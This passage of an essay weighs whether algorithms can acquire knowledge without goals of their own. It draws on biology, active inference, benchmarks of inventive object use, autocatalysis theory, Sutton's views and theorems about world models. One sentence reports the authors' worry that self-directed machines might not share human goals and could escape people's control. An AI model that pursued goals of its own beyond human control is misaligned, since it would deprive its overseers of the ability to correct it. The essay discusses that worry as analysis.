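$$\exists b\,\forall M\;\neg C(M,b)$$

The second claim does not follow from the first. For example, every finite list of whole numbers leaves out some number, but no number is missing from every list. Roli and colleagues in fact reject the second claim, saying that one can always extend a model to cover a behaviour it has left out. They add that statements that cannot be settled within number theory are very rare in practice. Jaeger and colleagues also call theirs an incompleteness argument, and allow that a program could imitate relevance realisation at least superficially.

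The remaining question is whether a learning system can add new categories to its own model or needs a person to add each one. Roli and colleagues have found a serious limit on algorithms only in the second case.

### Whether a fixed objective fixes the concepts

Roli and colleagues consider the objection that deep learning systems seem to add their own categories. They reply that a network's categories are implicit in its algorithm and training. A network can find correlations only between variables that someone has defined, and its designers choose the function it maximises. Without such a function, they argue, all accidental regularities would be equally meaningful.

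Proponents of this argument are right that learning needs some standard of success, but it doesn't follow that the standard determines which concepts a learner forms. Suppose a network learns to predict the height of the tide in a harbour from the date and time. High tides come about every 12 hours and 25 minutes and are highest around new and full moon. To predict well over many years, the network needs some internal quantity that keeps pace with the Moon, although neither its data nor its objective includes one. We say that the people who first connected the tides with the Moon discovered something, even though the pattern was implicit in their observations. That the pattern was also implicit in the network's data is therefore no reason to deny that the network discovered something.

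Roli and colleagues compare a computer program's possibilities to Lego. The bricks allow a vast number of combinations, but only in the ways they fit together. Someone with sticky tape and a knife can join and cut the bricks in ways that nobody defined beforehand. The comparison suits older planning programs, whose basic parts were concepts such as "breakable". The basic parts of a neural network are numbers, and these limit its concepts about as little as the alphabet limits what people can write about. Brains are also built from a limited range of cell types.

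A fixed objective does determine which distinctions training encourages. If a property of a new alloy makes no difference to any text in the training data, pretraining does not encourage a model to represent that property. Someone would have to describe the property to the model or connect the model to instruments that detect it. Developers also usually stop changing a model's weights when they release it. After that, the model can use new information in a prompt and combine concepts it already has, but it does not keep learning as an animal does. These limits on present systems result from the available data and how developers train models, not from the fact that the models are algorithms.

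Roli and colleagues extend their argument to mathematics, where they say insight is not algorithmic. This view has become harder to defend now that AI systems are making mathematical discoveries.

### Mimicry and machines made of cells

Another objection is that engineers may invent new kinds of computing. Roli and colleagues agree that this is possible, and restrict their claim to systems equivalent to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Robots built from living cells might escape the limit. Roli and colleagues find this prospect interesting but also worrying, because a machine that chose its own goals would not share ours and people might be unable to control it.

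The other objection is that nobody may be able to tell an agent from a sufficiently good imitation by observing them. Roli and colleagues call this objection "quite serious" and concede that, if it is correct, their argument may have no practical importance. People do see agency where there is none. At the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco, visitors tried to touch a dot of red light on a wall. A simple feedback mechanism moved the dot away at the last moment, so it seemed to want to escape. Roli and colleagues deny that they have made the same mistake about organisms. Their account explains how organisms maintain and repair themselves as well as how they pursue goals, so they think it explains more than a theory that treats agency as a kind of information processing.

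This is a fair reason to believe that bacteria are agents, but it doesn't show that a perfect imitation would lack knowledge. If a machine found as many new uses for objects as a crow does, the claim that algorithms cannot do so would be false. Roli and colleagues could still say that only the crow has affordances, because only it has goals of its own, but they would then be defining affordances rather than describing a limit on what machines can learn.

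### The same biology as advice to engineers

Biologists can accept most of this account of life without accepting the impossibility claim. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, agree that organisms are autopoietic and set their own goals. They define intelligence as the ability to reach a fixed goal by different means, a definition they attribute to William James.

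Experimenters have produced tadpoles with eyes on their tails, connected to the spinal cord instead of the brain, and the animals could still learn visual tasks. In newts, a cross-section of a kidney tubule normally contains eight to ten cells around a central channel. When researchers gave the cells extra copies of the genome, the cells grew larger and fewer of them joined to make the same tube. When the cells were very large, a single cell bent round to form the channel by itself.

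Pezzulo and Levin draw five design principles from such cases. Organisms have autonomy at every scale, from the cell upwards. They grow by assembling components that are themselves active. They continually rebuild their abilities, and they exploit the physical limits of their bodies. Constant signalling among the parts lets order arise from their interactions while the whole organism's goals direct them.

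They offer these principles to people who want to build better machines. They think current AI largely lacks organisms' flexibility and their ability to keep taking on new kinds of problems, but their definition does not exclude artificial systems in principle. They suggest that even a sorting algorithm might show a little intelligence if it works around a defect.

They can say this because they have a less demanding idea of a goal. For them, a system has a goal if it steers towards a preferred state, as a thermostat does. Jaeger and colleagues reject that approach and cite Levin's earlier work as an especially strong example of it. The two groups disagree about whether a machine would have to do what cells do, though they agree about much of what that is.

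The tadpoles and newts show how robust living things are, but they provide little evidence about what learning requires, since an organism could be robust for reasons unrelated to how it acquires knowledge. The paper discloses that Levin's laboratory receives research funding from Astonishing Labs, a company that hopes to work on AI inspired by biology.

### Tests of finding new uses for objects

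The claim that algorithms cannot improvise with the objects at hand can be tested directly. In *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik compare children with AI, asking in their subtitle what children can do that language and vision-language models "cannot (yet)". The "yet" leaves open the possibility that better models might close the gap, whereas Roli and colleagues hold that no algorithm ever could.

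In 2024 Tian and colleagues released MacGyver, a set of written problems that require using ordinary objects in unusual ways. In one problem, debris lies at the bottom of a deep pool, and the solver has only a short skimmer, a foam pool noodle broken in half, leaking goggles and some long tongs.

Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityBench*, gave 100 of these problems to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. They asked for answers both directly and with instructions to first list each object's parts, properties and possible uses. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, scored the results out of 5. The instructions raised the average feasibility score only from 3.44 to 3.52, and the model did worse on creativity. More orderly reasoning evidently did not supply what the model was missing.

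Qian and colleagues then built a much larger test. They used GPT-5.2 to describe 3,816 household objects, divided into 26,238 parts, and to list 157,427 uses for those parts. These included emergency uses, such as cutting something with the tip of a key. For each task, they picked one use and had the model write a situation that called for it. They added other objects as distractions and discarded tasks for which a model judged another solution better or just as plausible. They gave the remaining tasks, about 14,000, to ten models.

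| Model | Right object | Right object and right part |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62% | 26% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61% | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53% | 19% |
| Average of all ten | 51% | 19% |

The models often chose the right object but not the part of it that would do the job. When they had the right object, they chose the right part about 37% of the time. This is poor, but better than the roughly 15% expected from guessing, given that the objects have about seven parts on average.

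Size helped less than one might expect. Among the three Qwen models, which have about 4, 14 and 32 billion weights, most of the improvement came between the smallest and the middle one. GPT-5.2 is generally a stronger reasoner, but it chose the right part less often than the two larger Qwen models. When it did choose correctly, its explanations of how to use the part scored 3.9 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 2.6 for Qwen3-32B. All the models did better when the required use was more common or more natural.

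That last result gives the biologists some support, since systems that learn from text would be expected to do better on common uses, for which they have more examples. But people may also find common uses easier. The main results compare the models only with one another, not with people on the same tasks, so nobody can tell how much of the difficulty is peculiar to machines. Developers have also since released stronger models.

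The answer key raises another doubt. GPT-5.2 produced the descriptions, uses and tasks, but when it had to solve the tasks, its answers matched the answer key only 18% of the time. It may be much easier to think of uses for a key than to think of using a key to open a taped box. Alternatively, many tasks may have several good answers, only one of which earns a point. The tasks also describe every part, so a model does not have to notice a useful property itself, as the robot with the engine block would. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) describes a version with pictures of the scene, in which a model has to see that a key has a serrated edge. According to its introduction, models can propose solutions that sound plausible but would not work physically.

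An algorithm produced the 157,427 uses, many of which the objects' makers did not intend. If the right answers in this test count as finding new affordances, then algorithms can find them, although unreliably. Roli and colleagues could say that the answers don't count because the uses were implicit in the model's training. But then the wrong answers don't support their argument either, because the test doesn't measure the ability they mean.

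### Measuring self-sustaining organisation in AI

The first step of the argument, that organisms have closure and algorithms lack it, might also be testable by measurement. Kauffman, one of Roli's co-authors, had earlier proposed that life began with collective autocatalysis, in which molecules speed up one another's formation until the whole set sustains itself. In *Bridging two theoretical frameworks of autocatalysis*, Golnik, Gatter and colleagues (2026) describe the mathematical version of this idea, known as RAF ("reflexively autocatalytic and food-generated") theory. They prove that under mild conditions any such set also meets a separate chemical standard for autocatalysis, which concerns whether a network produces a net gain of its own ingredients.

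Let F be the food set, the things available from outside, and let R be a set of reactions. R is an RAF if every reaction r in it meets two conditions:

$$C(r)\cap\big(F\cup \text{products}(R)\big)\neq\emptyset,\qquad \text{reactants}(r)\subseteq \text{closure}_R(F)$$

Here C(r) is the set of catalysts for reaction r. The first condition is that at least one of these catalysts comes from the food or from another reaction in the set. The second is that reactions in the set can make everything r consumes, starting from the food. Suppose a and b are food, d catalyses the reaction that turns a into c, and c catalyses the reaction that turns b into d. Together the two reactions form an RAF, but neither does alone, because each needs the other's product as its catalyst.

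In 2026, Vieira and Gabora applied these definitions to AI in *Autocatalytic Constraint Closure as an Organizational Principle for Machine Consciousness*. Their subject is consciousness, but they also say that a coherent, self-maintaining model of the world needs this kind of closure. They treat a network's internal representations as the molecules, the operations that transform them as the reactions, and training data and prompts as the food. Their main example of a catalyst is the query used in attention, the operation that sets how much a language model draws on each part of a text. The query is a list of numbers that directs this operation.

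They suggest that a prompt containing a few examples of a new task sets off a temporary RAF, which lets the model perform the task and dissolves when the prompt changes. On their account, current models have closure only briefly and only to serve a user's goals. If they are right, closure comes in degrees and a model can have a little of it, so models differ less sharply from organisms than Roli and colleagues claim.

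Their experiments do not yet establish this. In one experiment, they simulated 20 elements and 50 possible reactions, with 3 elements as food, and varied the chance that any given element catalysed any given reaction. When that chance was below about 12%, the largest RAF had fewer than 5 reactions. Above about 15%, the largest RAF grew rapidly to include most of the reactions. This is a known property of random networks, and the simulation contained no AI system. In another experiment, they trained a tiny two-layer language model on an artificial language and found that its attention became more focused. They interpreted this change as the formation of an RAF but did not compute one.

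The definition is also looser than closure of constraints. If k is food and helps a turn into c, that single reaction satisfies both conditions, because a catalyst may come from the food, even though the reaction depends on nothing else that the system makes. In a language model, each layer's operations use the output of the layer before, so they could satisfy the definition as a simple chain. To find closure in the biologists' sense, researchers would have to show that representations in a trained model depend on one another in a loop, for instance by removing one and seeing whether the others fail to re-form. Vieira and Gabora leave even computing RAFs in real models to future work.

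## The argument from action, prediction and control

The biological argument left it unclear what having something at stake adds to learning. Supporters of active inference answer that an organism must act to stay within the narrow range of states it needs, and that each action tests its model of the world. Because their theory is mathematical, we can check which parts involve goals and which parts explain knowledge.

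### Perception as reducing free energy

The theory starts with a generative model, which is a probability distribution over sensations and their hidden causes. Suppose an animal knows that one of two closed boxes contains food and considers each box equally likely. The animal expects the smell to come from the left nine times out of ten if the food is in the left box, and one time in ten if the food is in the right box. It now smells food on the left.

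Averaged over the two possibilities, the model gave this sensation a probability of 0.5. Surprise, in the technical sense, is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is one bit in base 2. Averaging over two boxes is easy, but a real sensation could have a vast number of causes. The theory therefore replaces surprise with free energy, which depends only on the model and the animal's current belief. *Neuromodulatory Control and Language Recovery in Bilingual Aphasia*, which applies active inference to language disorders, defines free energy as complexity minus accuracy:

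$$F=D_{\text{KL}}\big[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\log P(o\mid s)\big]$$

Here o is the sensation, s is the hidden state, Q is the animal's belief about that state, and P is its model. Complexity measures how far the belief has moved from what the animal expected beforehand, and accuracy measures how well the belief explains the sensation. Rearranging the terms gives

$$F=-\log P(o)+D_{\text{KL}}\big[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s\mid o)\big]\;\geq\;-\log P(o)$$

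The second term is the distance between the animal's belief and the belief given by Bayes' rule. It cannot be negative, so free energy is never less than surprise. The table gives the values, in bits, for three beliefs the animal could form after smelling the food.

| Belief that the food is on the left | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −1.74 | 1.74 |
| 90% | 0.53 | −0.47 | 1.00 |
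| 100% | 1.00 | −0.15 | 1.15 |

Bayes' rule recommends 90%, and at that point free energy equals surprise. Ignoring the smell is worse, and so is jumping to certainty.

The animal has not yet acted, and what it has done so far resembles pretraining. Pretraining raises the log-probability that a model gives to its training texts, which lowers the model's average surprise. Active inference supposes that reducing prediction error is enough for a learner with sufficient capacity to build complex representations of the world. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argue in *Predictive Minds* that if this is right, we should expect language models to build them too, which favours the sufficiency claim.

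### Choosing what to do

Once the animal's belief is as good as it can be, the animal can reduce free energy further only by changing what it senses. *Five Fristonian Formulae* (Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues, 2025), a tribute to Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who devised the theory, describes motor commands as predictions of sensations. The brain predicts how a raised arm will feel, and the body moves to make the prediction true.

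In active inference, a goal is an expectation that an organism fulfils instead of revising. A hungry animal, for example, keeps expecting to be fed and does not simply come to expect hunger. *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* describes such expectations as "fixed priors" that work like wants. They are also the basis of the usual reply to the objection that an animal trying to avoid surprise would do best to stay in a dark, quiet room. Animals expect to be fed and warm, so a long stay in the room would be very surprising.

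An animal cannot calculate the free energy of sensations it has not had, so it ranks plans by their expected free energy:

$$G(\pi)=-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(s\mid o,\pi)-\log Q(s\mid\pi)\big]}_{\text{expected information gain}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(o\mid C)\big]}_{\text{expected satisfaction of preferences}}$$

Here π is a plan, and C represents the animal's preferences as probabilities, with high probabilities for preferred sensations. The animal chooses the plan with the lowest G.

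Suppose now that the animal has smelled nothing, so it still considers the two boxes equally likely to contain the food. The left box has a small window, and the animal can look through it without penalty before opening either box. The look reduces two equally likely possibilities to one, so it provides log₂ 2, or one bit, of information. If the glass were dirty and the animal saw correctly only three times out of four, the look would provide about 0.19 bits. Suppose also that the animal's preferences give finding food a probability of 0.9 and finding an empty box a probability of 0.1, and that it has no preference about what it sees through the window. With clean glass, the values in bits are as follows.

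| Plan | Expected information gain | Expected log-preference | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a box at random | 1 | −1.74 | 0.74 |
| Look, then open the box with food | 1 | −0.15 | −0.85 |
| Look, then open the empty box | 1 | −3.32 | 2.32 |

The animal looks and then opens the box with food, as one would hope.

### Whether curiosity would be enough

All three plans yield the same information. Opening a box at random reveals as much as looking does, because if the box is empty, the food must be in the other one. An animal that cared only about information would have a reason to look, or to open a box, instead of sitting still. But once it had looked, it would have no reason to prefer the full box to the empty one, so it might starve even though it knew where the food was. Preferences are needed to explain why the animal eats, but not how it knows where the food is.

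Preferences do affect which things an animal learns. Finding out whether a lid has an odd or even number of scratches also provides one bit of information, and the world contains countless facts like this. An animal with little time does better if it finds out about food first. This supports a practical need for preferences, since a learner without them might take a very long time to learn anything useful.

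Curiosity is itself a goal if goal-directedness means acting to bring about some outcomes rather than others, since a curious animal acts in order to know more. But if somebody else looks through the window and leaves a note saying which box has the food, a reader who trusts the note becomes less uncertain by exactly the same one bit. The formula measures how much an observation reveals, regardless of who arranged it. Choosing one's own observations may be a much faster way to learn, which experiments on passive learners can test, but the formula doesn't imply that it is necessary for knowledge.

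### A principle that also fits pendulums

The mathematics applies to many things besides animals. It requires a Markov blanket, a boundary through which the inside of a system interacts with the outside. Parr and colleagues say that the free energy principle describes organelles, cells, organs, organisms and societies. *The Problem of Meaning*, which defends the principle, accepts that it also fits swinging pendulums and the Watt governor, a device with spinning weights that kept steam engines at a steady speed. If two pendulum clocks hang from the same beam, each affects the other's movement, so one can describe each as inferring what the other is doing, though hardly anyone would say that the clocks know anything.

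In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, Friston argues that the statement that a system behaves as if it were making inferences can be exactly true at a suitable scale. Similarly, an astronomer can treat the Moon as a sphere when calculating its orbit, although someone planning to land there needs to know about the craters. This is a good defence of the description's accuracy, but if the description is equally accurate for a pendulum, we cannot use it to identify which systems have knowledge.

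*The Problem of Meaning* tries to narrow the range of relevant systems by distinguishing "mere" from "adaptive" active inference. The pendulums show only the "mere" kind because they cannot change their relation to their surroundings, whereas an adaptive system selects actions that reduce its expected free energy. Its example is a simulated bacterium that learned to swim towards food this way.

That excludes pendulums but not software, because the bacterium was a computer program with no metabolism. Some enactivists would say this proves the mathematics leaves out what matters. They object that organisms go through changes such as metamorphosis, which no return to a steady state can describe, and that the equations assume a symmetry between system and environment that real agents lack. *The Problem of Meaning* answers that it is too early to say whether the two approaches are incompatible.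 But supporters of the necessity claim can't use the free energy principle to establish it if these critics are right, and if the critics are wrong, a suitably designed program could meet the principle's conditions without being alive.

### Testing a model by acting

*Generating meaning*, by Pezzulo, Thomas Parr, Paul Cisek, Andy Clark and Friston, argues against passive AI on the grounds that acting tests a model in a way that learning from other people's data does not. This claim is narrower than the free energy principle. According to the paper's highlights, reproduced in MindBlog's *Comparing how generative AI and living organisms generate meaning suggests future direction* (2024), purposeful interaction also gives organisms "a sense of mattering" that grounds whatever they learn later. Pezzulo and his colleagues suggest that future AI might learn affordances by engaging with the world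 before, or instead of, training on passive data.

Intervening has an advantage over observing when the question is about causes. A barometer's needle usually falls before a storm. The needle might cause the storm, or falling air pressure might cause both. Records of the needle and the weather might fit either explanation, however many records there are. But if someone pushes the needle down by hand and no storm follows, that is evidence against the first explanation.

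Anyone who reads about this experiment can learn the same thing if the report says that a hand moved the needle. If a table lists only needle positions and weather, the reading from the moved needle will look like a failed forecast. Passive learners therefore depend on how well other people have recorded their interventions. They are also limited to the tests others chose to run, whereas an active learner can design a test for whatever it is unsure about. These are real disadvantages, but they don't show that every learner has to intervene, only that somebody does.

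Kulveit and colleagues reply directly to Pezzulo that passivity is a matter of degree. A language model's outputs end up on web pages and in other software, and they influence users, who may carry out the plans it gives them. In 2023, the models mostly lacked a quick way to learn from the effects of these outputs. Developers trained a new generation only about once a year, and little of what the previous generation had done affected the new one's training.

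Reward training with tools has since closed part of this gap, because the results of a model's actions now affect its weights. After release, the model again stops learning from those results in any lasting way if developers keep its weights fixed and give it no memory that carries over between tasks.

Kulveit and colleagues also use active inference to explain why language models state falsehoods as fact. They compare training on text to overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes to another year, place and speaker. If someone says that a woman drew her sword, the listener cannot tell whether this comes from history, a fantasy novel or a video game. A brain that learned only this way might find imaginary worlds as real as the actual one.

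This points to a more specific weakness than that nothing matters to the model. An animal always senses the world from where it is, but text comes from many places and times. To address this, Kulveit and colleagues propose presenting training documents in a more stable context and helping the model distinguish its own words from the user's. Neither change would give the model anything at stake, so if they worked, the problem would be the missing context rather than the absence of goals.

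### Whether the world must come before words

In their 2026 paper on grounded world models, Pezzulo and colleagues argue that children first learn to handle objects and deal with other people, and then attach words to what they already understand. In their view, current AI reverses this order. Engineers who build vision-language-action models, which control robots, often start with a trained language model and then attach images and movements to it. When asked to pass a fragile cup carefully, such a robot has to connect the word "fragile" with how hard to grip, whereas a child who has already broken a few things can connect the word with that experience.

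Much of their evidence comes from neuroscience. Grid cells, which lie in a region next to the hippocampus, fire at regularly spaced points as a rat moves around and help it keep track of where it is. The brain updates its estimate of position from the movement itself. The same system also seems to represent more abstract things. In one experiment, rats held down a lever while a tone changed pitch and let go when it reached a target. Cells that respond to places when a rat explores a room responded to particular pitches. Researchers have also found signs of a grid-like code in macaques choosing between rewards of different size and probability, and in people making inferences about how competent and popular fictional characters were.

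Other examples concern action and motivation. Some visual pathways help specify which actions are currently possible, while others supply information for choosing among them. Animals also act to create new possibilities, as when a monkey climbs along a branch to bring fruit within reach. When there is a lot to find out, a signalling system based on noradrenaline raises arousal and the rate of learning. Its role is somewhat like that of the information term in expected free energy. The systems that regulate the body are closer to the preference term. They predict needs before they arise, so a person may buy an umbrella before getting wet. Pezzulo and colleagues say that these systems give organisms their own signals of success and failure, whereas engineers usually add goals to an AI late in its development. They also describe circuits that help an animal tell the effects of its own movements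 from outside events.

The research on navigation does not clearly support the necessity claim. Grid-cell activity and some hippocampal sequences can appear before an animal has any experience of navigating. Pezzulo and colleagues conclude that the system is largely preconfigured and that action then aligns it with the world. If so, a rat gets much of the structure of its model from evolution rather than from pursuing its own goals. The rat's ancestors had to pursue goals to survive, but the people who wrote a language model's training texts had goals too, so appealing to the ancestors' goals makes the rat's position more like the model's.

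The order in which people learn is also weak evidence. An adult may know about volcanoes only from books. Pezzulo and colleagues could answer that this adult understands the books by drawing on experience of heat, height and rock. That is plausible for people, but it doesn't settle whether a learner could get such a foundation in another way, which is the point in dispute. Pezzulo and colleagues allow that active and passive learning might converge on similar representations of some domains, such as space. They also suggest that language dominates current AI partly because text is compact, plentiful and well suited to existing hardware, which are engineering advantages rather than evidence about how knowledge is acquired.

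### Sutton's argument that knowledge needs a goal

Richard Sutton bases his argument on an agent's experience rather than on brains or free energy. He describes that experience as a continuing stream of sensation, action and reward. On his account, the agent's knowledge consists of claims about this stream, such as what will happen if it takes a certain action, and it can test those claims against what happens next. In his interview with Patel, he denied that language models have anything comparable. He also rejected the idea that pretraining gives a model provisional knowledge that later experience can improve. "You can't have prior knowledge if you don't have ground truth", he said, and he thinks that without a goal there is no right thing to say.

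This argument conflates the standard for a good action, which depends on a goal, with the standard for a correct prediction, which depends on what happens. A forecaster who does not care whether it rains can still be wrong about it. Sutton seems to accept this distinction. In the same interview, he described modelling the world as an even simpler case, because one predicts something and then sees whether it happens. He also said that an agent's transition model, its beliefs about the consequences of actions, is "not learned from reward" but from all the agent's sensations, of which reward is a small but crucial part.

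Patel argued that predicting the next token supplies the standard Sutton was asking for, since training corrects the model when its prediction is wrong. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response. Patel pointed out that one can ask a model how a user is likely to reply. Sutton agreed that it would give an answer, but denied that this was a prediction in any substantial sense. He said that if the user replied differently, the model would not be surprised, because nothing in it would change.

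Sutton's answer fits a released model with fixed weights fairly well, although such a model can adjust to surprises within a conversation. It does not fit pretraining, where the model predicts text written by someone else and a wrong prediction changes the model. Predicting the text can also mean predicting what happened. If a chemist writes in a laboratory notebook that acid was added and the litmus paper turned red, a model that assigns a high probability to "red" has correctly predicted the colour of the litmus paper by predicting what the chemist wrote.

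The standard is imperfect, because if the chemist wrote down the wrong colour, training would favour the wrong colour. Pretraining checks a model against the record and only indirectly against the world. Errors and gaps in the record are therefore a reason to worry, but pretraining still has a ground truth.

Sutton has a better argument for learning from experience after training, which is that the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything beforehand. A new employee has to find out what a particular client likes and how a particular company works, and no general collection of text contains this. Sutton is surely right that a useful assistant should keep learning. But the employee already had knowledge from their education when they started the job, and a system can likewise have knowledge from its training data before it learns from experience.

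Patel also brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who studies how skills pass between generations. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes so many steps that nobody could work them all out alone, and Henrich thinks learners have to begin by copying their elders. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to the trial-and-error learning and prediction that people share with other animals. The example suggests that a learner can gain a great deal from other people's trials, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because apprentice hunters have goals of their own.

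### What the theorems about world models prove

Supporters of a link between goals and knowledge sometimes cite mathematical results. The oldest is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 under a title claiming that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They consider a regulator that responds to a system in order to keep some outcome steady, and they measure steadiness by the entropy of the outcome. They prove that the simplest of the best possible regulators always gives the same response to the same state of the system. If S is the system's state and R is the response, then

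$$R=h(S)$$

Suppose the weather raises a room's temperature by 5 degrees, lowers it by 5 or leaves it alone, each with equal probability, and an air conditioner can make the same three changes. If the air conditioner stays on one setting, the room has three equally likely temperatures, with an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If it always counteracts the weather, the temperature never changes and the entropy is zero. Its setting is then determined by the weather, which is all that "model" means in the theorem. A list of three settings, one for each effect of the weather, would be enough. The air conditioner need not have learned the list, and it may be unable to predict tomorrow's weather.

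Researchers sometimes cite the theorem for more than it proves. *An Investigation of the Free Energy Principle for Emotion Recognition* cites Conant and Ashby to support the claim that an agent must minimise free energy or prediction errors to predict its environment accurately. But their theorem is about control and does not involve free energy.

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent's decisions can reveal a much richer kind of model, one of cause and effect. Suppose an agent consults a barometer to decide whether to carry an umbrella, and is told of any change, such as someone jamming the needle or the climate becoming wetter. If it keeps making the best decision under a wide enough range of such changes, an observer can work out from its decisions how the relevant variables cause one another. If its decisions are only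 nearly the best, the observer can recover an approximate causal model. The proof assumes that no one decision is best in every condition, and that the agent's decision does not affect those variables, as carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather.

Conversely, they prove that someone with the right causal model can work out good decisions under these changes, but only if that person also knows which outcomes the agent is supposed to prefer, since the causal model doesn't specify them.

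*General agents contain world models* (2025) drops the assumption that decisions don't affect the world. It considers an agent that sees the current state of its environment and can be given goals that take several steps. The environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and every state can be reached from every other. If the agent's failure rate stays below some limit for all goals up to a certain length, an observer can recover an approximate model of the environment from the agent's choices alone.

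The proof uses an agent's choices between goals to work out what it predicts. Suppose a lever sometimes opens a gate, and a researcher wants to know how often an agent thinks it works. The researcher asks the agent to choose whether to aim for more than k openings in the next 100 pulls or for k at most. A competent agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. If it switches goals when k is about 70, the lever must work about 70% of the time. Ten pulls would give a much rougher estimate, as would an agent that often chose badly, so the result is stronger for agents that can pursue longer goals with fewer failures. It gives no such guarantee for agents that consider only the next step.

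*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues for the same conclusion when agents see only part of their surroundings. But none of these results supports the necessity claim. Most of them show that competent action requires a model of the world, and Richens and Everitt's second result shows that a model and known preferences are enough for good decisions. The necessity claim needs an argument that knowledge of the world requires goals, which does not follow from either.

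Defenders of language models may find the 2025 theorem more useful than their opponents do. It implies that if an agent built on a language model were reliable enough at all multi-step goals up to a given length in some environment, it would have to contain a model of that environment. Sutton doubts that language models have such a model. Good scores on a selection of tasks would not be enough to show that an agent has one, since the theorem assumes competence at every goal up to that length.

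Engineers already treat knowing and acting as separable. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the 2025 theorem as a reason to train language models to simulate the environments in which agents work. In one of the two arrangements it describes, the agent tries to complete a task and a separate simulator only predicts what the environment would do next.

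## The case that predicting text is enough

Engineers train such a simulator only to predict, but those who think this is enough argue that prediction can teach a system how the world works. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told Patel in 2023 that predicting the next token well means that "you understand the underlying reality that led to ...". In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) call this intuition natural but not formal, and make it more precise by working out what a perfect predictor has to keep track of.

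### Why prediction can require a hidden cause

Since pretraining raises the log-probability that a model gives to its training texts, it lowers the model's loss, which is the average negative log-probability per token. If h is the text so far, P gives the true probabilities of what comes next and P with the subscript θ gives the model's, the expected loss on the next token has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 P_\theta(x\mid h)\big]=H\big[P(\cdot\mid h)\big]+D_{\text{KL}}\big[P(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid h)\big]$$

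The first part is the entropy of the next token, which no predictor can remove. The second is a penalty for wrong probabilities, which is zero only if the model's probabilities are the true ones.

Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, flips it repeatedly and writes down the results. The first coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. The text consists of the letters H and T and never mentions a coin. After two heads, the probability that the first coin is in use is

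$$\frac{0.5\times0.9^2}{0.5\times0.9^2+0.5\times0.1^2}\approx0.988$$

The probability of a third head is therefore 0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1, or about 0.890. A model that always predicts 0.5 has an expected loss of 1 bit on the third flip. The best predictor has an expected loss of about 0.50 bits, and someone who knew which coin it was would do only slightly better, at 0.47 bits.

To reach the lowest loss, then, a model must track which coin is being flipped, even though the coin's identity never appears in its data. A model that only counts letters is still tracking the coin if it uses the count correctly, because the count contains the same information as the belief about the coin. Each head in excess of the tails multiplies the odds in favour of the first coin by nine.

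A better objection is that the example is too easy. Anyone who knows the probability of the next head can work out the probability of each coin, so a model might seem to represent the coin when it represents only the next flip. Shai and colleagues describe a source where the two can be told apart. It repeats a three-token pattern of 0, then 1, then either at random. A reader who joins partway through and sees "01" knows that the random token comes next. A reader who sees "10" cannot tell whether the 0 was the random token or the start of the pattern. Both should give each possible next token a probability of 50%. But if a 0 follows, the first reader should be certain that the token after it will be 0, and the second that it will be 1.

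A perfect predictor therefore has to distinguish any two histories that lead to different futures, even if a 0 is equally likely to come next after both. This has been proved for recurrent networks, which keep only a running summary of what they have read. It is less clear whether it applies to transformers, the networks behind nearly all language models, because a transformer can look back over the text at every step and could ignore the difference until it affects the next token.

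Researchers have arrived several times at this minimal summary of the past. According to *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), reinforcement learning researchers also reached it, as a basis for choosing actions. An agent and a pure predictor can therefore need much the same summary, although only the agent uses it for more than prediction.

### Belief states inside transformers

Shai and colleagues call this summary a belief state. It gives a probability to each hidden state the source might be in. When a new token x arrives, an ideal observer updates the belief b as follows:

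$$b'_j=\frac{\sum_i b_i\,T^{(x)}_{ij}}{\sum_{i,k} b_i\,T^{(x)}_{ik}}$$

Here T is the probability that a source in state i produces x and moves to state j. The coin is the simplest case, because its hidden state never changes.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on text from sources they had designed, then looked for the belief state in the networks' activations, the numbers a network computes as it reads. One source had three hidden states, so each belief consists of three probabilities and can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points an ideal observer passes through form a fractal. A linear probe, a weighted sum fitted to the activations, recovered this fractal from the transformer's last layer. The pattern emerged gradually during training and disappeared when the researchers shuffled which belief went with which text.

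A second source produced two random bits and then a third that showed whether they differed. An ideal observer of this source has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same next-token probabilities. The distances between belief states inside the network closely matched the true distances, with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect match). They matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well, with an R² of 0.31. The transformer had kept distinctions that weren't needed to predict the next token, although no single layer held all of them.

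These were toy systems, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in six ordinary language models, the largest with about 9 billion weights. Without training the models, they gave them sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 artificial sources, 30 of which they designed for the study. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the source.

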